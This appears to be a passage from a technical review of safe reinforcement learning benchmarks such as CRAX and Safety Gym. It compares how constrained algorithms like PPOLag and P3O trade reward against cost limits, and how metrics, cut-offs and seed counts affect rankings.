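PPOLag was safe in 96% of cases and exceeded the limit only once, by 0.3, but it rarely had the highest reward among the safe algorithms. P3O was safe in 71% of cases and had the highest safe reward in eight, more than any other algorithm. One of those eight was the hardest level of Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk with four particular feet off the ground. That result means little, because P3O's reward was 0.1 and the other safe algorithms all scored 0.0.

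### What PPOCost says about fixed penalties

PPOCost, which subtracts cost from reward with a penalty coefficient of 1 on every task, was safe in 50% of cases. Tomilin and colleagues tried different safety settings for five of the other algorithms but report no such test for PPOCost's coefficient. Their comparison shows that one untuned coefficient often fails across 24 different problems, but not how a coefficient tuned for each task would do.

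The coefficient also fails to explain most of PPOCost's 12 violations. On the easiest level of Push, PPOCost had a reward of 26.9 and a cost of 150.8, while FOCOPS had a reward of 64.3 and a cost of 24.4. With a penalty coefficient λ, the two policies are worth

$$26.9 - 150.8\lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad 64.3 - 24.4\lambda$$

and the second is larger for every λ from zero upwards. FOCOPS's policy is better by PPOCost's own standard, whatever the coefficient, but PPOCost's training didn't find it. In seven of the 12 violations, some other algorithm found a safe policy with both more reward and less cost. A different coefficient might have made such a policy easier to find, but so might a change that has nothing to do with safety.

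In three other cases the coefficient really was too small. On level 2 of Height, PPOCost had a reward of 3,657 and a cost of 33.8, and the best safe policy, from P3O, had 2,311 and 4.5. P3O's policy becomes the better one only if

$$\lambda > \frac{3657 - 2311}{33.8 - 4.5} \approx 46$$

On the hardest level of Circle, a coefficient of about 1.4 would have been enough to favour PPOLag's safe policy over PPOCost's unsafe one. A coefficient of 46 would be far too high, because PPOLag's policy, with a reward of 53.5 and a cost of 18.7, would then score about −807. The robot would score higher by staying still in a safe place.

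In other recent experiments, the right coefficient also depended on the task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight fixed coefficients from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. The largest coefficient that left agents with at least 75% of their unpenalised return was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) describes an agent that should explore widely without entering holes. When the researchers lowered the cost of a hole, they needed a larger coefficient to get similar results. This is expected, since only the product of coefficient and cost affects training.

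A fairer comparison would test the fixed penalty with several coefficients. *OSIL* (2026) includes one on a Circle task with the Point robot, where the agent learns from recorded behaviour. The researchers tried five values from 0.0001 to 0.1, both as a fixed coefficient and as the setting that governs an adaptive one. The adaptive version was also sensitive to its setting, but it consistently learned policies with lower cost. This supports adaptive penalties, but lower cost alone doesn't make a policy better, because an agent can also lower its cost by doing less of the task.

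PPOCost earned more reward than PPOLag in four of the 11 cases where both were safe. On level 2 of Circle, PPOCost earned 82.8 at a cost of 9.3, while PPOLag earned 64.5 at a cost of 24.2. PPOLag is a Lagrangian method, so it aims for the best return within the limit, but here it fell far short of that.

### Penalising only the excess

P3O also uses a penalty, but of a different kind. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that methods like P3O apply the penalty only after the policy exceeds the limit. Leaving out the approximations that make it trainable, the objective is

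$$\max_\pi\ \big[\,J_r(\pi) - \kappa\,\max(0,\ J_c(\pi) - d)\,\big]$$

where κ is the penalty coefficient. Cost below *d* is free.

This removes the difficulty with policies A and B, which had returns of 10 and 4 and costs of 50 and 0. If the agent runs A in a fraction *q* of episodes, its return is 4 + 6*q* and its cost is 50*q*. There is no penalty up to *q* = 0.5, so running A more often is better until then. Beyond that point, the penalty grows at a rate of 50κ, which outweighs the extra return if κ is above 0.12. The even mixture is then the only best choice, which a penalty on all cost could never make it. The designer needs only a large enough coefficient, which is much easier to find than an exact one. Hazra and colleagues prove a similar result for their own variant, under Slater's condition.

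*CSPO* (2026) points out that smooth penalties, which have no sharp corner at the limit, typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity. If the penalty is the square of the excess, for example, the best mixture of A and B overshoots the limit by 0.06/κ. At κ = 0.01 its cost is 31, and no finite coefficient brings it down to the limit of 25. Very large coefficients can also make training noisier and the resulting policies too cautious.

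CRAX's version of P3O starts κ at 0.01, multiplies it by 1.1 when the cost is over the limit and by 0.9 when it isn't, and caps it at 50. We would expect this to keep the cost near the limit, and it often does. In all seven of P3O's violations, the cost was between 25.2 and 29.0, while in PPOCost's it ranged from 33.8 to 418. Hazra and colleagues object that a penalty that starts only at the limit gives the agent no reason to keep a margin. They add a small bonus for staying below the limit, and the bonus levels off so that it doesn't reward excessive caution.

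### Limits that don't bind

PPO ignores cost, but it still stayed within the limit of 25 in three cases: the easiest level of Height, where its average cost was 20.2, and the first two levels of Pathway. Since an algorithm can meet the limit there without trying to, these cases compare algorithms on reward alone, and a "safe" result on them is not evidence that an algorithm can obey a limit. PPO had the highest safe reward in two of the three.

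PPO's cost is only a rough test of whether a limit binds, because PPO doesn't always find the best unconstrained policy. Tomilin and colleagues also trained SAC, another unconstrained algorithm, on the easiest level of Height, and its cost exceeded the limit, so the limit might bind for a more capable agent.

A constrained algorithm should lose no reward when the limit doesn't bind. PPOLag's penalty coefficient starts at zero and should stay there on these tasks, so PPOLag should behave like PPO. It did slightly better than PPO on Pathway's first level, but on Height it earned 2,793 against PPO's 5,230, even though its average cost in the evaluations never exceeded the limit during training.

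One possible cause is that CRAX updates the coefficient using a per-step limit of 25 divided by the episode length, which is 0.025 for Height. A humanoid that falls after 200 steps with a total cost of 6 is far below 25, but its cost per step is 0.03. If the algorithm averages cost over the steps taken, it would treat this humanoid as unsafe and raise the penalty. Chance or an unrelated difference between the two programs could also be responsible. Either way, the limit itself can account for little of the 47% loss.

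### Harder levels and the conflict with reward

CRAX's levels are designed partly to make reward and cost conflict. Height lowers the ceiling from 1.30 to 1.15 and then 1.00 metres, Velocity cuts the speed limit by a quarter and then by half, and Reach raises the number of hazards around the robot arm from four to ten. On the hardest level, PPO exceeds the cost limit on all eight tasks.

The next table gives reward as a share of PPO's on the same task and level. "Best" is the highest reward of any safe policy, including PPO's policy where it was safe.

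| Task | Best, level 1 | Best, level 2 | Best, level 3 | PPOLag, level 1 | PPOLag, level 2 | PPOLag, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 94% | 244% | 218% | 94% | 56% | 27% |
| Push | 100% | 74% | 82% | 41% | 20% | 12% |
| Circle | 90% | 69% | 45% | 71% | 51% | 42% |
| Reach | 86% | 92% | 61% | 49% | 33% | 9% |
| Velocity | 45% | 30% | 35% | 45% | 27% | 33% |
| Height | 100% | 65% | 71% | 53% | 48% | 51% |
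| Lift | 99% | 80% | 1% | 92% | 29% | 0% |
| Pathway | 111% | 100% | 39% | 109% | 65% | 19% |

PPOLag kept 69% of PPO's reward on average at level 1, 41% at level 2 and 24% at level 3. The best safe policies kept much more on most tasks, so a large part of PPOLag's loss is due to the algorithm.

On level 1, most tasks have a safe policy that earns nearly as much reward as PPO. In one recorded episode of Goal, PPO's robot went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while CRPO's went around most of the hazards and reached 31. The conflict is more basic on Circle's hardest level, where the path that earns the most reward lies outside the permitted area. PPO's robot stayed outside for the whole episode, while CRPO's ran a tighter loop inside the boundary, which necessarily earns less.

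The figures above 200% for Goal are probably due to PPO learning the task poorly. Enforcing the limit can't raise the best possible reward, because an unconstrained agent could follow the same policy. The best unconstrained reward on level 2 is therefore at least the 73.3 that FOCOPS earned, and PPO's 30.0 is a poor estimate of it. An agent that learns to avoid the solid obstacles in levels 2 and 3 may also get stuck less often, but PPOSauté earned 61.3 on level 2 while breaking the limit badly, so an agent can earn far more than PPO without obeying the limit.

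PPO's results are also noisy. According to CRAX's list of level settings, only the speed limit changes between levels of Velocity. PPO ignores that limit, so it should earn about the same reward on all three levels, but it earned 5,376, 5,966 and 2,583. Measured against 5,966 instead of 2,583, the best safe policy on level 3 kept 15% of the reward rather than 35%.

In Push, the levels change the goal's speed, starting from zero. This makes the task itself harder, so a tighter constraint only partly explains any drop in reward. On the walking tasks, the alive bonus also inflates the shares.

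### Moving the limit

Changing the limit while keeping the task the same is a cleaner way to measure how much reward is lost to the limit. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with limits of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to each one, and its reward fell as the limit got tighter. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by substantially more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

This pattern makes sense if an agent gives up its least valuable violations first. It also fits the duality result, which implies that each equal step in loosening the limit raises the best achievable return by the same amount as the previous step or less. The reward lost by tightening the limit therefore depends on the starting point, and a figure measured at 25 will probably understate the loss at 15. The lower limit also fixes the problem with Height, since PPO's cost of 20.2 is below 25 but above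 15.

Wagner and colleagues found a less consistent pattern in Safety-Gymnasium when they compared limits of 0 and 15 for existing algorithms. On the velocity tasks and on Circle with the Car robot, the looser limit made agents much less safe without substantially raising their reward. On harder navigation tasks, it raised reward modestly and clearly reduced safety. They estimate that agents need an average cost of around 17 to make progress on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on Push with Point, and well below 1 on the velocity and Circle tasks. A shared limit of 25 is therefore loose for the velocity and Circle tasks but only just workable for the hardest navigation tasks.

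### A limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO, which aims for zero cost, with ten other algorithms whose cost limit they set to zero. They trained each algorithm on seven tasks with five seeds, and used an existing library's default settings for the other ten. The table shows two of the tasks. "Clean" is the share of episodes without a violation.

| Algorithm | Car Goal return | Car Goal cost | Car Goal clean | Hopper return | Hopper cost | Hopper clean |
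|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.1 | 18 | 66% | 860 | 0.0 | 100% |
| CPO | −0.89 | 13 | 82% | 880 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.29 | 16 | 75% | 160 | 2.1 | 60% |
| PPO-Lag | 2.6 | 54 | 45% | 890 | 2.9 | 58% |
| CUP | 6.1 | 110 | 15% | 1,400 | 0.43 | 72% |

None of these five algorithms could do the Car Goal task both well and safely. CPO was the safest, but its return was negative, which an agent can get by moving away from the goal. SB-TRPO was somewhat less safe but earned a small positive return. CUP earned nearly three times SB-TRPO's return but incurred six times its safety cost.

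SB-TRPO's advantage is more convincing on Push, where it had a return of 0.53 and 71% clean episodes with the Car robot, while CPO and both Lagrangian methods had negative returns. On Circle with Car, SB-TRPO had a return of 7.5 and 99% clean episodes, compared with 13 and 81% for TRPO-Lag, so the choice depends on how much return the designer would give up for fewer violations. Even if every episode with a violation counts as zero return, TRPO-Lag averages 11 and SB-TRPO 7.5.

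In Hopper, little of the measured loss may be due to the limit. The speeding allowed by a limit of 25 accounts for only about 32 of the roughly 1,740 points, so lowering the limit to zero should reduce the return by about 2%. But CPO's return was 1,713 in Ji and colleagues' experiments with a limit of 25 and only 880 here. If the reward includes the usual alive bonus, returns below 1,000 mean that CPO's and SB-TRPO's Hoppers often fell early.

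SB-TRPO has no cost limit to tune, but the designer must still trade reward against safety when choosing what fraction of the available cost reduction each update must achieve. When Wagner and colleagues raised this fraction from 0.6 to 0.9, more episodes were free of safety violations but reward fell, and the tradeoff was nearly linear.

### How much depends on the settings

Hazra and colleagues call Lagrangian methods very sensitive to their parameters. The CRAX experiments support this for reward but much less for safety. Tomilin and colleagues varied one setting at a time on the easiest levels of Goal, Push and Reach, with three seeds. On Goal and Push, the costs of PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit in all but one configuration. The methods kept to the limit less reliably on Reach, where PPOLag's cost rose to 32.0 without the usual bonus for trying varied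 actions, and to 28.3 when its penalty coefficient changed ten times as fast.

PPOSauté was far more fragile. On Goal, it earned a reward of 36.9 at a cost of 99.8 when the discount on its remaining cost allowance was 0.95. At 0.999, its cost fell to 0.2 but its reward fell to −0.6, so neither setting produced an agent that was both safe and useful.

Researchers have also tried to reduce the swings in the penalty coefficient. PPOPID uses a controller that responds to the current excess over the limit, its accumulated total and its rate of change. In CRAX, PPOPID violated the limit less during training than PPOLag on every level 1 task where either method violated it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports smaller swings than with either earlier method.

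Settings unrelated to safety had the largest effects on reward. PPO and the algorithms built on it limit how far each update can change the policy. Tomilin and colleagues set this limit to 0.3 in their main experiments. Lowering it to 0.1 raised PPOLag's reward on Push from 25.3 to 81.2, with the cost still at 24.9. When they changed the speed of the penalty updates instead, its reward on Push stayed between 23.7 and 39.4.

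In the main experiments, unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 64.5 on Push, with a cost of 228. PPOLag earned 59% less under the safety limit, but with one ordinary setting lowered, it obeys the same limit and earns more than PPO did. PPO would probably improve with the lower setting too, so measuring how much reward the limit takes away on Push would require tuning PPO just as carefully.

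## How a return and a cost are turned into a ranking

A benchmark that separates cost from reward gives two numbers for each policy, which don't by themselves produce a single ranking. Suppose one training run ends with a return of 20 and a cumulative cost of 26, and another ends with a return of 5 and a cost of 0. Multiplying cost by a fixed penalty coefficient and subtracting the result from return would rank them, but someone would again have to choose how much weight to give safety. The first run ranks higher only if the coefficient is below 15/26, or about 0.58.

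### Safety Gym's rules

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that keeps it, whatever their returns. At a limit of 25, the clean run therefore ranks above the fast run, even though its return is a quarter of the fast run's and the fast run is only 4% over the limit.

Agents that keep the limit are compared on their return and their cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training:

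$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total steps during training}}$$

When two such agents have trained for the same number of steps, one dominates the other if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other measure.

These rules leave many pairs unranked. If the fast run's cost were 24 instead of 26, both runs would stay within the limit. The fast run would have the higher return, but if the clean run had the lower cost rate, neither would dominate. The rules also don't rank two agents that both exceed the limit, even if one has a cost of 26 and the other 260. Ray and colleagues accept that other rules will suit other situations.

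### Measuring safety during training

Ray and colleagues call their use of cost rate "potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. It is easier to interpret than total cost, and it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. Multiplying it by episode length also gives the average cost per episode during training, which can be compared directly with the limit. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, that average is within the limit if the cost rate is at most 0.025.

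"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges one weakness of the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training: a long run can dilute early harm. Suppose an agent has a cost of 0.1 per step for its first million steps and 0.02 after that. After 10 million steps, the training length for the Point and Car robots, its cost rate is 0.028, which is over the limit of 0.025. After 100 million steps, the training length for Doggo, the rate is 0.021 and within the limit, even though the early harm was the same.

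The other weakness is that cost rate doesn't distinguish a steady run from one that swings between safe and unsafe behaviour. Tomilin and colleagues use a measure for CRAX that does. Their cumulative violation counts only the cost above the limit, averages it over training and divides by the limit:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(0,\ \hat C(t)-d\big)\,dt$$

Here $\hat C(t)$ is the average cost per episode after *t* training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0.5 means that the average excess was half the limit. Three invented runs with 1,000-step episodes show how the measures differ:

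| Cost per episode during training | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 0 for half of training, 40 for the other half | 0.020 | 0.3 |
| Always 2 | 0.002 | 0 |

Cumulative violation can be used to identify the unstable run, but it rates costs of 20 and 2 as equally good. Cost rate distinguishes between those two costs but doesn't identify the unstable run. Both come from the same training record, so a benchmark can easily report both.

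Tomilin and colleagues also measure how early an algorithm earns its reward. Reward efficiency is the average return over training divided by the best final return among the constrained algorithms compared on the task. An agent that earned nothing for the first half of training and matched that best return throughout the second half would score 0.5.

On the easiest level of CRAX, P3O had the highest average reward efficiency of the four algorithms compared, at 0.59, against 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task where any algorithm broke the limit, except Circle. Reward efficiency includes reward earned while over the limit, so P3O's score may partly reflect its unsafe behaviour. The score also depends on which algorithms are in the comparison, because adding one with a higher final return would lower the others' scores.

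### Averaging over tasks

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so Ray and colleagues express each result as a fraction of PPO's before averaging:

$$\bar J_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar M_c = \frac{\max(0,\ J_c-d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\ J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d)}, \qquad \bar\rho_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}}$$

The ranking uses the normalised return, violation and cost rate, with ε set to one millionth. An algorithm's average violation should be zero or "within noise of zero", and algorithms that meet this condition are compared on return and cost rate.

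This is more lenient than the rule for single runs, which ranks the fast run below every compliant agent. If PPO had a cost of 125 on the fast run's task, the fast run's normalised violation would be 1/100, or 0.01. PPO-Lagrangian's average was larger, at 0.026, yet Ray and colleagues describe the Lagrangian methods as more or less reliably enforcing the constraints.

The ranking can also depend on the choice of tasks. Over all 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian but also a higher cost rate (0.265 against 0.245), so neither dominates. On the shorter recommended list of six environments, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate is 0.001 lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, so TRPO-Lagrangian dominates.

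The ε in the violation formula prevents division by zero if PPO stays within the limit by itself. But in that case, another algorithm's excess of 1 becomes a normalised violation of a million, which would dominate the average. The formula therefore wouldn't work unchanged in CRAX, where PPO stayed within the limit in three cases.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use different formulas for agents that learn from recorded behaviour instead of by trial and error:

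$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C+\varepsilon}{d+\varepsilon}$$

Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task, and ε is zero unless the cost limit is zero. An agent counts as safe if its normalised cost is below 1, so the fast run, at 1.04, would count as unsafe. Like Safety Gym's rules, this approach puts safety before reward.

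Subtracting the minimum return cancels any constant amount that every policy earns. It doesn't fully cancel an alive bonus, because a robot that falls early receives less of it.

Liu and colleagues train each algorithm at three cost limits and average the results, so no single limit decides the outcome. But the average can hide a failure. Normalised costs of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.9 average just under 1, even though the agent incurred nearly twice the cost that one limit allowed. Averaging across tasks has the same problem. One of their algorithms, BC-Safe, imitates only recorded episodes that stayed within the limit. Its normalised cost averages 0.75 over 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, which is within the limit, but it was above 1 on four of them and reached 3.38 on one. Ray and colleagues' formula avoids this because it counts any cost below the limit as zero violation, so a very safe result on one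 task can't offset an unsafe result on another.

### A strict cut-off and noisy measurements

CRAX's main summary counts each algorithm's wins, meaning the cases where it had the highest safe reward. Under this rule, the fast run loses to the clean run if its cost is 26 but beats it if its cost is 24.

Cases this close are common. On the easiest level of Goal, FOCOPS had a reward of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, while PPOLag had a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9, so PPOLag won. On the hardest level of Reach, CRPO had the highest reward of any algorithm near the limit, 140.0, but its cost rounded to 25.0 and counted as unsafe, so FOCOPS won with a reward of 125.4.

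Algorithms designed to earn as much reward as the cost limit allows often end up with a cost close to that limit. Of the 120 results from PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO, 33 had a cost within 1 of the limit. The next table shows what would change for the same trained policies if a cost of up to 26 counted as safe.

| Algorithm | Safe results, below 25 | Safe results, up to 26 | Wins, below 25 | Wins, up to 26 |
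|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 23 | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 22 | 6 | 5 |
| PPOPID | 19 | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 19 | 8 | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 | 19 | 3 | 5 |

P3O stays first, but CRPO catches up with FOCOPS on wins and with P3O on safe results.

A strict cut-off is reasonable in principle, because a designer who would accept a cost of 26 should set the limit at 26. But a benchmark measures the average cost with some error. If the cost per episode had a standard deviation of 20, the standard error over CRAX's 128 evaluation episodes would be 20/√128, or about 1.8. A policy with a true average cost of 24 would then appear to exceed a limit of 25 in about 29% of evaluations.

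One remedy is to train with a lower cost limit than the one used in evaluation, such as 23 instead of 25. Another is to mark a result as undecided when its margin of error includes the evaluation limit.

Counting wins also discards the size of each win. On the easiest level of Pathway, P3O beat PPOSauté by 9,137 to 9,095. This difference of less than 0.5% counts as much as a win by a factor of two.

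### Counting only clean episodes

Wagner and colleagues judge each episode separately. Besides the share of episodes without violations, which they call the safety probability, they report a safe reward. This is the average return after setting the return of every episode with a violation to zero:

$$\text{safe reward} = \mathbb{E}\big[R \cdot \mathbf{1}\{C = 0\}\big]$$

where *R* and *C* are the return and cost of one episode, and the last factor is 1 if the cost is zero and 0 otherwise.

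For the same average cost of 26, the fast run's safe reward depends on how its violations are spread across episodes. If every episode has a cost of 26, its safe reward is 0 and the clean run ranks higher with 5. If 2.6% of episodes have a cost of 1,000 and the rest have none, the fast run ranks higher, with a safe reward of about 19.5, assuming every episode returns 20.

Safe reward works badly when returns are negative, because a violation then raises an episode's score to zero. On Goal with the Car robot, CPO's average return was −0.89, but its safe reward was higher, at −0.73. The measure also depends on where the designer sets the zero point of the reward. For example, adding an alive bonus raises the score of each episode without a violation but leaves the others at zero.

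An algorithm can still have a high safe reward while often being unsafe. When Wagner and colleagues mark the best safe reward on a task, they therefore consider only methods with a safety probability of at least 50%. Similarly, they mark the best safety probability only among methods with a positive safe reward. The 50% threshold matters on Goal with the Point robot:

| Method | Safe reward | Safety probability |
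|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 2.2 | 34% |
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.09 | 79% |

SB-TRPO has the best safe reward at a minimum threshold of 50%, but FOCOPS would have the best at 30% and TRPO-Lag at 70%. A 50% threshold is also hard to reconcile with the goal of no violations, though a much higher one would have left no useful method on this task.

### How many seeds a ranking needs

Training the same algorithm with a different random seed can produce a very different policy. Tomilin and colleagues trained their eight algorithms with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each CRAX task and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final results. They expressed the half-width of each interval as a percentage of the mean, then averaged the percentages for reward and cost.

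| Seeds | Average margin of error |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

Suppose two algorithms have average returns of 100 and 120 with five seeds each. With margins of ±22%, their intervals run from 78 to 122 and from about 94 to 146, so we can't tell from this experiment which is better. With the same margin, a cost of 24 could be from about 19 to 29, so it could be above or below the limit.

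The margin of error shrank only slowly after five seeds. With ten, as in CRAX's main experiments, it was about 5% on Goal and Circle but about 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway. P3O's narrow win on Pathway is therefore well within the margin of error. Even with 20 seeds, the margin stayed at about 30% on the hardest tasks, because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

A small sample can also look more reliable than it is. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. This is a particular concern for older results, since Ray and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used three seeds, and Wagner and colleagues used five. Averaging over many tasks, as Ray and colleagues did, reduces the noise in an overall score, but a single-task ranking from three seeds deserves little confidence.

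### Comparing scores between suites

CRAX's scores aren't comparable with published results from the older Safety-Gymnasium on most of the tasks the two suites share. Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made the tasks harder because their faster simulator allows much longer training. The Goal and Push tasks have more goals and denser hazards of various shapes and sizes, inside a walled arena.

The velocity tasks are the exception, since a standard robot and a speed limit define them almost completely. Tomilin and colleagues checked how well the suites agree by training PPO-Lagrangian on Ant in both, with ten seeds and the same speed limit of 2.62 metres per second. They turned off CRAX's reward scaling and shortened its velocity episodes from the usual 2,000 steps to 1,000. With 1,000 steps, a cost limit of 25 allows speeding on 2.5% of steps, compared with 1.25% at 2,000 steps.

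In both suites, the return settled near 3,000 and the cost fluctuated around 25. But the agent in CRAX reached that return after about 1 million steps, compared with about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and exceeded the cost limit by less during training. The suites calculate contact forces differently, and the two versions of the algorithm also differ. Final scores on this task are therefore comparable after these adjustments, but measures of the whole training run, such as cost rate and reward efficiency, are not.

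Liu and colleagues found that a method can count as safe on one task and unsafe on another with a nearly identical definition. Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym both have a Circle task for a car. BC-Safe had a normalised cost of 0.84 in Bullet-Safety-Gym, which counts as safe, but 1.38 and 3.38 on the two levels in Safety-Gymnasium. CDT, which predicts actions from the preceding sequence of events, had a cost of 0.95 in Bullet-Safety-Gym, but 1.73 and 2.53 in Safety-Gymnasium. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter simulation steps, which may make training harder.
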